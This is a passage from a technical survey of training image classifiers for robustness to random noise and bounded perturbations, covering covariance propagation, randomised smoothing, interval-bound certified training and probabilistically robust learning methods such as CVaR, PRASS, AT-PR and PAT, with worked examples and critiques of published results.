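To estimate a failure probability, the program also needs the variances and covariances of the scores. Suppose the right label $c$ and its strongest rival $r$ have jointly Gaussian scores with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The difference between the two scores is then Gaussian too. Its mean is $\mu_c-\mu_r$ and its variance is $\Sigma_{cc}+\Sigma_{rr}-2\Sigma_{cr}$, so the probability that the right label wins is

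$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_r}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{cc}+\Sigma_{rr}-2\Sigma_{cr}}}\right).$$

For example, let the mean margin be 2, both variances 1 and the covariance 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1, and the right label has the higher score 97.7 percent of the time. Ignoring the covariance gives a variance of 2 and a probability of 92.1 percent, so the computed failure probability is more than three times the true one. Here the error overestimates the risk, but if the covariance were −0.5, ignoring it would make the network look safer than it is.

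Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021) train on this probability in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*. It compares the right label with only one wrong label, although they treat it as a lower bound on the probability of a correct prediction. In CIFAR-10, each image has nine wrong labels. If each one beats the right label on a different 2.3 percent of noise draws, the classifier fails on about 20 percent of draws.

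### From noise to a guarantee

Zhen and colleagues wanted a guarantee against attackers as well as resistance to noise. They used *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It turns a network $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which predicts the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel.

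The theorem says the following. Suppose that under this noise $f$ gives label $c$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A$ is at least $p_B$. Then $g$ predicts $c$ for every change to the input whose Euclidean length is less than

$$C_R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$C_R$ is a *certified radius*. The proof bounds how much an attacker can change the label probabilities by moving the input, and with it the centre of the noise, by a distance $d$. Of all the regions of input space that the noise hits with probability $p_A$, the one that loses the most probability has a flat edge at right angles to the move, and its probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. Similarly, a rival label's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+d/\sigma)$. Label $c$ remains the most probable until these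 two bounds are equal, at $d=C_R$.

If $p_B=1-p_A$, the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is $\sigma$ times the mean margin divided by its standard deviation. With $\sigma=0.25$ and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the example above has a radius of 0.5. Ignoring the covariance gives a radius of 0.35.

A radius of 0.5 is small compared with the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 13.9. An attacker limited to a length of 0.5 can change every input by about 2 of the 255 levels. Random changes mostly cancel, so the classifier can withstand random changes about 28 times as long as the longest adversarial change that the theorem covers.

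The guarantee applies to $g$, not $f$, so the finished system must classify many noisy copies of each input. The theorem guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

### Training for a larger radius

Zhen and colleagues add a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero once the radius reaches a target $\Gamma$:

$$\max\left(0,\ \Gamma-\sigma\,\frac{\mu_c-\mu_r}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{cc}+\Sigma_{rr}-2\Sigma_{cr}}}\right).$$

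This is a chance constraint in another form. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\Gamma=0.5$, the penalty is zero exactly when the computed probability of losing to the rival is at most 2.3 percent. Unlike the quantile penalties in the previous section, it divides the mean margin by the standard deviation, so the network can't lower it by shrinking all its scores, which would change no prediction. But when the mean margin is negative, a larger standard deviation makes the penalty smaller, so training would reward a noisier output. Zhen and colleagues formulate the penalty for cases where the true label has the highest mean score. On CIFAR-10, they switch it on only after 100 of the 200 passes through the data.

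Tracking every covariance is infeasible for large images. The first layer of Zhen and colleagues' ImageNet network outputs about 800,000 numbers, which have some 320 billion covariances between them. They keep a single 64-by-64 covariance matrix for that layer by assuming that the noise has the same covariance at every pixel. To allow for correlations between pixels, they multiply the variance at each convolution by $1+r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is an assumed limit on those correlations. They leave the covariance unchanged at each ReLU, although a ReLU reduces the variance. They also remove the normalisation layers and replace maximum pooling, which their method can't handle, with average pooling.

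The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$. They measured the radii by sampling, so errors in the propagation formulas affect the training but not the measurements. At this noise level, radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to failure probabilities of 15.9, 2.3 and 0.13 percent for $f$ under the noise, so each middle column shows the share of test images that meet a chance constraint.

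| Training method | $g$ is correct | Failure below 15.9% | Failure below 2.3% | Failure below 0.13% | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 |
| Radius penalty, sampled (MACER) | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 |
| Radius penalty, propagated | 80% | 72% | 55% | 37% | 0.518 |

Propagation achieved about three quarters of sampling's gain in average radius, and training was up to five times as fast. The two methods were nearly equal at the loosest tolerance, but sampling's advantage grew as the tolerance got stricter. The Gaussian approximation may be least accurate in the tails, which would explain this pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. With $\sigma=0.5$, propagation achieved only about a fifth of the gain, with an average radius of 0.543 compared with 0.726 for sampling and 0.491 for noise training.

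On ImageNet, propagation slightly beat sampling, with an average radius of 0.425 against 0.418 at $\sigma=0.25$. The speed-up was only 1.5 times, because the sampling method draws fewer samples per image on large datasets. This may also explain why sampling lost its lead.

The computed variances get less accurate with depth. In an 18-layer network, the computed variance was 5 percent above the sampled one at the first layer and 70 percent above it at the seventeenth. In a deeper network, it was 5.6 times the sampled variance at the 33rd layer. If the computed variance of the margin is also 5.6 times the true variance, the computed radius is less than half the true one, and training keeps penalising images that already meet the target.

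The designer chooses $r_{\max}$, so the variance is not guaranteed to be an overestimate, which would at least err on the side of caution. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the average radius was 0.509 with $r_{\max}=0$, 0.597 with 0.2 and 0.520 with 0.4. Compared with the 0.2 setting, assuming no correlation between pixels reduced the radius about as much as assuming too much correlation.

### What followed in smoothing

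Smoothing usually relies on training the network on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this as one of smoothing's main limitations, because such training takes more computation and lowers accuracy on clean images. The theorem holds for any network, but a network trained without noise often changes its label when noise is added, which makes its certified radius small or zero. Denoised smoothing avoids the need to train the classifier on noisy inputs by denoising each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

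Testing also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certification uses up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which amounts to more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict how often each label would win under the noise. It then calibrates those predictions once on held-out data, so that the certified radii hold with high probability. Like covariance propagation, *RRISE* replaces sampling with prediction, but its calibration step checks the predictions against real outcomes.

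*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a network to estimate a suitable noise level for each input instead of using a single level for all of them. Training the estimator for ImageNet took 63 hours on eight graphics cards. The paper cites another whose title calls the average certified radius a poor metric. One possible reason is that the average can rise more when an already reliable classification improves than when a wrong one is corrected. At $\sigma=0.25$, raising an image's probability of a correct label from 97.7 to 99.87 percent adds 0.25 to its radius, while turning a misclassified image into one that $f$ gets right on 75 percent of draws adds only 0.17. The first change doesn't help a designer with a tolerance of 5 percent, because that image already met the chance constraint.

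### Comparing the right label with every rival

Petersen and colleagues apply the same formula to every wrong label, to get the probability that the correct label scores higher. Their *pairwise loss* turns each of the $n-1$ probabilities into a loss and averages the results. They compute the covariance matrix of the scores by linearised propagation.

No closed formula gives the probability that one of many correlated Gaussian scores is the highest, so the method compares labels in pairs. Averaging the pairwise probabilities can overstate how often the classifier is right. If the right label always beats eight rivals and beats the ninth half the time, the average is 94 percent, but the classifier fails on half the draws. The strongest-rival formula would give 50 percent.

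A second version of the loss replaces the Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. If two scores have centres $x_c$ and $x_r$ and widths $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_r$, the right label wins with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{x_c-x_r}{\gamma_c+\gamma_r}\right).$$

With a distance of 2 between the centres and widths of 1, the probability is only 75 percent. The distance would have to be about 28 for it to reach 97.7 percent. A network trained on the Cauchy loss therefore needs much larger margins before the loss levels off.

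Petersen and colleagues tested the losses on MNIST with a small network of three convolutional layers. They attacked the trained networks with a repeated gradient search that could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels. The network trained with Gaussian propagation and full covariances classified 85 percent of the attacked images correctly, compared with 14 percent for ordinary training. An older method, which used a different loss and moment matching without covariances, did not improve accuracy on the attacked images.

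Training on noise should give some protection against attacks, because noise and attacks both do less damage when the margin changes slowly with the input. Suppose the margin is linear and its gradient $g$ has length $\|g\|$. An attack that changes each of the 784 pixels by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon\|g\|=28\,\varepsilon\|g\|$, which is $1.76\,\|g\|$ for 16 levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the margin a standard deviation of $0.5\,\|g\|$. A margin of 3.5 standard deviations therefore rules out a successful attack, but it requires a failure probability of about 0.02 percent under the noise. This bound would not rule out an attack on a network that only just met a tolerance of 1 percent.

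The gain also depended on how the program propagated the noise. Without covariances, the network resisted attacks only if training assumed rather large input noise, which makes up for the spread that such propagation loses at each layer. In another experiment with a five-layer network, the best accuracy required larger input noise the more layers the distribution passed through, which supports this explanation. Tuning the noise level can make the training work, but the level then no longer describes the real sensor, so the computed failure probability doesn't apply to real noise.

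Against random noise, the pattern reversed, and the version without covariances worked best when the assumed noise was fairly small. A designer who wants resistance to both may therefore find no single setting that works. Good settings for each method spanned four to six orders of magnitude, which makes tuning easy but also suggests that the loss makes the network less sensitive in general rather than holding it to a particular tolerance.

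A network with zero gradients can defeat a gradient-based attack without being robust, so Petersen and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for some of the pixels. They also tried attacks based on two losses and reported the more damaging one. They acknowledge that their networks were still less robust than adversarially trained ones. For the colour images of CIFAR-10, they report attack results only for the Cauchy version and the Gaussian version without covariances, not for the version that did best on digits.

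In *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Carannante, Dera and colleagues (2021) had found a similar gain from a different kind of uncertainty, a Gaussian distribution that the network learns over its weights. At each activation function, the program draws samples of the layer's values (1,000 for MNIST), applies the function to each, and passes on the mean and covariance of the results. The table shows the accuracy on MNIST of a network with one convolutional layer.

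| Network | Clean images | Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 | Attack, strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 70% | 14% |
| Uncertain weights, no propagation | 96% | 76% | 45% |
| Uncertain weights, linearised propagation | 96% | 85% | 81% |
| Uncertain weights, sampled propagation | 97% | 86% | 83% |

Propagating a covariance made a large difference, while improving the propagation formula added only one or two percentage points. The formula may matter more over more layers. The attack was a single gradient step meant to make the network classify each digit as a 3. This is a much weaker test than an attack that searches over many steps, so the 83 percent isn't comparable with the 85 percent that Petersen and colleagues reported.

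### Keeping the whole output set safe

If the designer has only a bounded set of perturbations, the network can be trained on the set of outputs these perturbations can produce. *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) does this with the exact output set for a regression task. The network has two inputs, ten hidden neurons, two outputs and about 50 weights. Its output must stay out of a square unsafe region.

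The method represents the outputs with *constrained zonotopes*, which are zonotopes whose shared variables must also satisfy linear equations. The overlap of two constrained zonotopes is also a constrained zonotope, so the program can check whether the outputs collide with the unsafe region. It finds the smallest limit $v$ on the size of the shared variables at which the overlap contains a point. The two sets collide if $v$ is at most 1. The loss is $1-v$, which has a useful gradient because it changes smoothly as the sets move apart.

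With the exact method, a thousand training steps took about five hours, compared with half a second without the constraint. The method is slow because each hidden neuron can be on or off, so ten neurons can split the set into as many as 1,024 pieces, and each additional neuron doubles that maximum. Chung and colleagues note that their program used only 1 to 5 percent of the graphics card's capacity, so a more efficient program would be faster, but the doubling would remain.

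The trained network avoided the unsafe region. Its error on the training data was 0.0127, compared with 0.0039 for the unconstrained network. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the target function itself enters the unsafe region. At the input (1, 1), for instance, both target outputs are 1.84, and the unsafe region covers values from 1 to 2.

### Why loose bounds train better

Interval propagation is the practical choice for image classifiers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calculates the width of the box that bounds the first layer's outputs by multiplying the radius of the uncertainty set by the absolute values of the weights. At the final layer, the program subtracts the highest possible score of each rival label from the lowest possible score of the right label, and puts these worst-case margins into the cross-entropy loss. Training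 then minimises an upper bound on the largest loss that any perturbation in the set can cause, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound because its search may miss the worst perturbation.

The bound can be very pessimistic. For example, if the right label's score lies between 3 and 6 and the rival label's between 2 and 5, the interval margin is $3-5=-2$, which gives a loss of 2.13. But if the two scores always rise and fall together by the same amount, the true margin is 1 everywhere and the worst loss is 0.31.

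Intervals are the loosest bounds, yet in practice they have trained better networks than tighter bounds such as zonotopes. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations from earlier work. Tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes gradient descent harder. Training on intervals also changes the network so that its intervals become accurate. The network can do this by avoiding weights whose effects cancel, because intervals can't represent the cancellation. But useful features often depend on cancellation, as when an edge detector subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. This is probably one reason that networks trained only on intervals lose accuracy on clean images.

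### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation in the set changes the label. The best methods now mix adversarial training with intervals. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, builds on one called CC-IBP, which computes the loss from a blend of two margins:

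$$m=(1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,m_{\text{interval}}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is adversarial training, and with $\alpha=1$ it is interval training. If the margin under attack is 1 and the interval bound is −2, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a blended margin of 0.7 and a loss of 0.40.

The blended loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so a verifier has to provide the guarantee after training. Modern verifiers split the problem into cases, such as whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and bound each case until they find a proof or a counterexample. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with network size. Adversarially trained networks are usually too hard to verify in reasonable time, but the interval term keeps the network simple enough for the verifier to finish.

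Both 2026 methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student being trained. Such teachers are more accurate on clean images and resist attacks better in tests, but verifiers can prove little about them. De Palma trains the student's last hidden layer to stay close to the teacher's, again using a blend of the attack's values and the interval bounds for the student. The method improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on standard image tests, and the students far surpassed their teachers in certified accuracy.

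Melis and colleagues use the teacher's predicted probabilities instead, and keep the teacher out of the interval bounds:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{attack}})\big)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{interval}}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Melis and colleagues prove that the first term gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. If the teacher assigns a blurred picture a 70 percent chance of being a cat, the student is trained to output 70 percent under attack instead of 100. The extra computation is one pass through the teacher.

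AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy so far on several standard tests for ReLU networks. In a like-for-like comparison, matching the teacher's probabilities gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching its hidden layer. Using teachers narrows the long-standing gap in clean accuracy between certified and adversarially trained networks, but adversarially trained networks are still ahead. De Palma describes the clean accuracy of the best certified networks as still far from ideal.

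A box certificate also limits the failure probability under random noise, but only if the noise is mild. The network can fail only when at least one pixel value leaves the box. For 3,072 independent Gaussian errors to all stay inside on 99 percent of draws, the box must extend about 4.7 standard deviations each way. A certificate for changes of up to 8 levels therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 percent for noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 levels. The smoothing experiments on CIFAR-10 used noise of at least 64 levels. A network with a box certificate may well be safe under noise much stronger than 1.7 levels, but the designer has to check this by sampling.

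## Training classifiers with sampled perturbations

A designer who already has to test a network on random perturbations can also train it on them. The designer must then choose how to combine the sampled losses into one number, since averaging them gives rare failures little weight and taking the largest makes the result depend on a single unlucky draw.

### Ignoring the worst perturbations

In probabilistically robust learning, Robey and colleagues choose a tolerance $\rho$ and ignore the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations for each image. Training minimises the highest loss among the rest:

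$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min\big\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)>u]\le\rho\big\}\Big].$$

The inner expression is a quantile of the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the whole formula gives the share of images on which the network breaks its chance constraint. Because the quantile is hard to minimise, the program instead minimises CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, which are the ones the original objective leaves out.

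Each image in a batch has its own threshold $\alpha$, and the training loop has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ perturbations of the image and compute the loss on each perturbed copy.
2. Find the share $s$ of copies with a loss of at least $\alpha$, and change $\alpha$ by $\eta_\alpha(s/\rho-1)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size. The threshold rises if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the copies reach it and falls if fewer do.
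3. Repeat the first two steps $T$ times with fresh perturbations.
4. Average the amounts by which the losses exceed $\alpha$, divide by $\rho$, and move the network's weights to reduce the result. Copies below the threshold have no effect.

With 20 copies and a tolerance of 10 percent, $\alpha$ settles at a value that two of the copies exceed. Robey and colleagues used 20 copies and a step size of 1, and found little benefit from more than ten rounds. Ten rounds of 20 copies take 200 network evaluations per image, while a ten-step adversarial search takes the equivalent of about 30, yet they describe their method as needing much less computation than adversarial training.

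Small tolerances cause trouble in this loop. Suppose the tolerance $\rho$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ starts at zero. All 20 losses exceed $\alpha$, so in the published pseudocode the first update raises it to 99. It then falls by 1 per round and is at 90 after ten rounds, far above any ordinary loss, so the weights don't change. Robey and colleagues mention that training may be unstable for small $\rho$.

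They therefore treated $\rho$ as a setting to tune, trying values from 0.01 to 4. Larger values tended to give better probabilistic robustness, but a tolerance above 1 has no meaning as a probability. Since $s/\rho$ then can't exceed 1, the threshold falls below every loss, all copies count equally, and the method becomes noise training with several copies per image and a smaller step.

### Results on CIFAR-10

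The main test used ResNet-18 and uniform noise that changed pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per test image and counted the images that the network classified correctly under at least 99 percent of the perturbations.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Right on at least 99% of draws | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
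| Noise training | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial, best variant (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method beat the best adversarially trained network by 5.65 percentage points on the 99 percent criterion and kept almost all of its clean accuracy, but it offered no protection against attacks. It led the next-best method by 1.8 points on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, and by 0.2 points on handwritten digits.

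Most of the new method's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained network's accuracy drops 1.9 points from clean images to the 99 percent criterion, while the new method's drops 5.3. The adversarially trained network is therefore less likely to change a correct answer under noise, but it classifies fewer clean images correctly.

Noise training did no better than ordinary training in this table, although Zhao cites earlier work in which it improved PR considerably. Robey and colleagues don't report which $\rho$ they selected for the table. If it was 1 or more, the winning method was also a form of noise training, and its nine-point lead over the noise-training row would come from the number of copies or the step size, not from CVaR.

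### The cost in accuracy and in examples

Robey and colleagues' first theoretical claim is that tolerating a few failures makes robustness almost free when inputs have many dimensions. They study two classes of points, each a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier separates them, and perturbations come uniformly from a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. An attacker can push a point a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary. If the classifier may fail on a fraction $\rho$ of the ball, the distance that matters in $d$ dimensions is only about

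$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and a tolerance of 1 percent, this is 4 percent of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their centres lie at distance 2 from the boundary and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The classifier then gets 2.3 percent of clean points wrong. Because random changes mostly cancel in a linear score, it breaks the chance constraint on only 2.5 percent of points, but an attacker can make it fail on 15.9 percent.

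This result is limited evidence about clean accuracy. When the classes are equally common, the same classifier is best for clean points, random perturbations and attacks, so none of these goals reduces clean accuracy. As the dimension grows, the gap between the error on clean points and the share of violated chance constraints shrinks. The proof doesn't cover image classifiers, which aren't linear.

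The second claim concerns the number of training examples. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers measures its richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ordinary accuracy, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough examples will lead to a nearly optimal classifier. Robey and colleagues construct a class whose members fail only in tiny regions around certain points. A learner that must prevent every failure has to tell these regions apart, while a learner with a tolerance $\rho$ can ignore them. The number of examples that worst-case training needs grows with $\log_2(1/\rho)$, which is only about 20 even at a tolerance of one in a million, while training with the tolerance needs no more examples than ordinary learning.

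Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that other classes behave very differently. To the neighbourhood of each point, they add a region where every classifier in the class fails. Its probability is exactly the tolerance $\rho$, so any further region of failure, however small its probability, breaks the chance constraint. The class still has a VC dimension of at most 1, but no *proper* learner, one that must return a classifier from the class, can learn it. For any number of examples, they construct a case where one classifier meets every constraint but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning one that breaks more than an eighth of them. The perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ordinary ball, and the result holds for every tolerance below 1.

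Each result proves only that some class with the stated behaviour exists, so the two don't contradict each other. Together they show that a tolerance sometimes, but not always, removes the need for extra examples. Neither construction resembles a neural network trained on photographs.

Raman and colleagues also showed how to avoid this difficulty, which arises because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the failure probability crosses the tolerance $\rho$. If the loss instead changes gradually with the failure probability, every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable by minimising the loss on the examples. For right-or-wrong losses, CVaR has this property, because it equals $\min(p/\rho,\,1)$ when the failure probability is $p$. CVaR, which Robey and colleagues chose as a substitute for convenience, therefore also has the stronger theoretical guarantee. But its slope is $1/\rho$, and in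 bounds of this kind a tolerance ten times stricter requires about a hundred times as many examples.

### A wrong answer that costs nothing

If a classifier mislabels an image but correctly labels nearly all perturbed copies of it, the failure probability is below the tolerance and the loss is zero. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, illustrate this with two data points and a classifier whose decision region has a thin spike reaching exactly to one of them. The classifier mislabels that point but is still a perfect solution under the original objective.

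They repair the objective by taking, for each image, the larger of the ordinary loss and the probabilistic one. The total is the ordinary error plus the share of correctly labelled images that break the chance constraint. Only images close to the decision boundary contribute to the second part, so it behaves like a measure of the boundary's length, and the repaired method penalises long, jagged boundaries.

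With the CVaR loss, the repaired objective also approaches ordinary training as $\rho$ grows and it becomes more lenient. The original objective does not approach ordinary training for any value of $\rho$, although Robey and colleagues wanted a method that ranges between ordinary and adversarial training.

The hard threshold causes a further problem when the neighbourhoods of two differently labelled points overlap. If the threshold allows errors on most of the overlap for each point, a classifier can divide the overlap into arbitrarily fine stripes and still have zero loss. Bungert and colleagues could not prove that the hard-threshold problem always has a best classifier, but they proved that the CVaR version does.

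How much the spikes matter depends on the application. An error at the exact clean input is harmless if a sensor always adds noise, because that input will almost never occur, but it is a real failure for a classifier that often receives clean images. Robey and colleagues' network correctly classified 93.82 percent of clean images and 93.77 percent of noisy ones. If spikes were common, its accuracy would probably be lower on clean images than on noisy ones.

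### An exponential loss and a moving distribution

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*PRASS*, 2024) replace CVaR with entropic value at risk, which is the Chernoff bound on the quantile with $t$ chosen to make the bound tightest. It uses every sampled loss, whereas CVaR uses only those in the tail, and they argue that it therefore describes the risk more fully.

With few samples, the advantage disappears. Entropic value at risk always lies between CVaR and the largest loss. At a tolerance of 1 percent and with 100 samples or fewer, CVaR equals the largest sampled loss, so entropic value at risk equals it too.

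PRASS also changes the perturbation distribution during training. Before updating the network, it draws perturbations from a Gaussian, gives more weight to those with high losses, and shifts the Gaussian towards them. It then trains the network on the shifted distribution. This resembles the search used in non-parametric probabilistic robustness, but PRASS does it inside the training loop.

On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 1 percent, the network trained with PRASS had a clean accuracy of 91.99 percent and classified 87.01 percent of test images correctly under at least 99 percent of perturbations. An adversarially trained network scored 80.31 and 78.32 percent on the same two measures. Under attack, the PRASS network's accuracy was 5.09 percent. Its score on the 99 percent criterion was 11 points lower on test images than on training images, a smaller gap than the 31 points for the adversarially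 trained network's accuracy under attack.

Zhang and colleagues support this with a bound on the gap that grows only with the logarithm of the network's width. But the bound also contains the factor $2e^{t(c+\Gamma)}/t$, where $c$ is the largest possible loss and $\Gamma$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change. With $t=1$, $c=10$ and $\Gamma=1$, this factor is about 120,000, so the bound is useless at such settings.

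Some of the reported numbers can't be right. Any image that a network classifies correctly under 99 percent of perturbations also meets a 90 percent criterion, so the stricter criterion can't have the higher pass rate. But the table for CIFAR-100 reports that 64.51 percent of test images meet the 99 percent criterion and only 59.71 percent meet the 90 percent one. The results for ordinary training show the same reversal. The columns may be switched in places. The best PRASS network beat Robey and colleagues' method by 0.5 points in a direct comparison on handwritten digits at a tolerance of 5 percent, which is too small a difference to show that the entropic loss or the moving distribution helps.

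### The widest failing neighbourhood

Adversarial training for probabilistic robustness (AT-PR), which appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, keeps the structure of adversarial training but searches for a different perturbation. As Zhao describes it, AT-PR looks not for the highest loss but for the misclassified point with the widest neighbourhood in which every input also fails:

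$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ k\quad\text{such that the network fails on every input within distance } k \text{ of } x+\delta.$$

The method looks for broad peaks in the loss because they contribute much more to the failure probability than tall, narrow ones. According to *PRBench*, this amounts in practice to running the usual gradient search several times and keeping the result with the widest coverage.

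The width of a failing neighbourhood is a poor guide to its probability when there are thousands of inputs. For an image with 3,072 inputs, a box half as wide as the uncertainty set contains about one part in $10^{925}$ of the set's volume. Practically all random perturbations fall outside such a box, so removing the widest failing neighbourhood need not change the failure probability noticeably. If the boundary near the image is flat, the point with the widest failing neighbourhood is also the one furthest beyond the boundary, which ordinary adversarial training would find. Zhao notes that the two searches sometimes pick the same point.

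### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir published *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT) in September 2026. It starts from two distributions over images. The *distance distribution* is proportional to $e^{-c_1\|x'-x\|^2}$ and favours images $x'$ near the original $x$. The *victim distribution* is proportional to $e^{c_2\ell(x')}$ and favours images with a high loss $\ell$. Adversarial examples lie where the two overlap, so pushing the distributions apart should make them rarer. The main theorem formalizes this idea as a lower bound on PR that contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

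The bound is simpler than it looks. In the proof, the terms with the divergence add up to $c_2$ times the average loss under the distance distribution, and $c_2$ then cancels. What remains is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure})\le\frac{\text{average loss under the distance distribution}}{\text{smallest loss of any misclassified input}}.$$

For the cross-entropy loss, the denominator is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, because a network that picks the wrong label assigns the right one a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most about 14 percent. Noise training improves the bound by lowering the average loss under random noise.

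PAT is closer to adversarial training because of how it estimates this average. It samples perturbations from the product of the two distributions, which makes harmful ones more likely, and corrects for this by weighting each sample in proportion to $e^{-c_2\ell}$. With enough samples per image, the correction is exact and the result is again noise training.

But PAT draws only one perturbation per image and normalises the weights across a batch of 256 different images. With $c_2=0.42$, an image with a loss of 10 would get one sixty-seventh the weight of an image with a loss of 0, and training would neglect the difficult images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir therefore replaced $c_2$ in the weights with a smoothing factor $\beta=0.001$, which makes the two weights differ by 1 percent. This change also removes almost all of the correction that connected the samples to the bound.

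The sampler also adds much less noise than the theory requires. It uses Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise. Each run starts from a random image and takes 100 steps that pull it towards the original and towards a higher loss. With the published step size of 0.3, standard Langevin dynamics would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.77 at each step, while PAT uses 0.001. The sampler therefore works almost like an ordinary attack, and stops where the two pulls balance.

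Another mismatch comes from setting $c_1=0.3$, which corresponds to a distance distribution with a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel before clipping, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The bound therefore applies to images that noise has made unrecognisable. As trained, it gives no guarantee for the noise scales used in the tests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2.

The table shows PR at the largest noise scale, 0.2, for ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2. PR is often higher than clean accuracy, so it presumably covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. It isn't comparable with Robey and colleagues' percentages.

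| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 77.03% | 79.98% | 46.90% | 58.99% |
| AT-PR | 78.22% | 80.23% | 47.64% | 61.58% |
| Best other method | 78.77% | 81.93% | 56.24% | 66.51% |
| PAT without weights | 79.81% | 79.25% | 59.83% | 63.98% |
| PAT | 80.62% | 82.19% | 59.78% | 67.12% |

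PAT has the highest PR of the complete methods in every column. AT-PR is close to ordinary adversarial training, as expected if the two searches often find similar points. But PAT is less resistant to attacks than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAT classified 32.53 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 45.80 percent for adversarial training.

### Can the weights explain the gain?

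On CIFAR-100 with WRN-50-2, adding the weights raised PR from 63.98 to 67.12 percent, and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir conclude that the weights are essential. But with $\beta=0.001$, two images whose losses differ by 2 get weights that differ by only 0.2 percent. Even a difference of 10 has about the same effect as removing one in a hundred of the hardest images from the training data. Such small changes in weight seem unlikely to explain a three-point gain.

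Their own analysis supports this, showing that with an exact sampler and large batches, PAT minimises an exponential risk with $t=c_2-\beta$. The weights therefore change $t$ from 0.42 to 0.419, which changes the relative importance of the training images by at most 1 percent if losses stay below 10.

Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. A tiny change in the gradients can alter the course of training, just as a new random seed would, so each comparison with and without weights also includes random variation between runs. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Across the four pairs in the table, the weights changed PR by +0.81, +2.94, −0.05 and +3.14 points. Three of the four changes are positive, but four pairs are too few to rule out chance.

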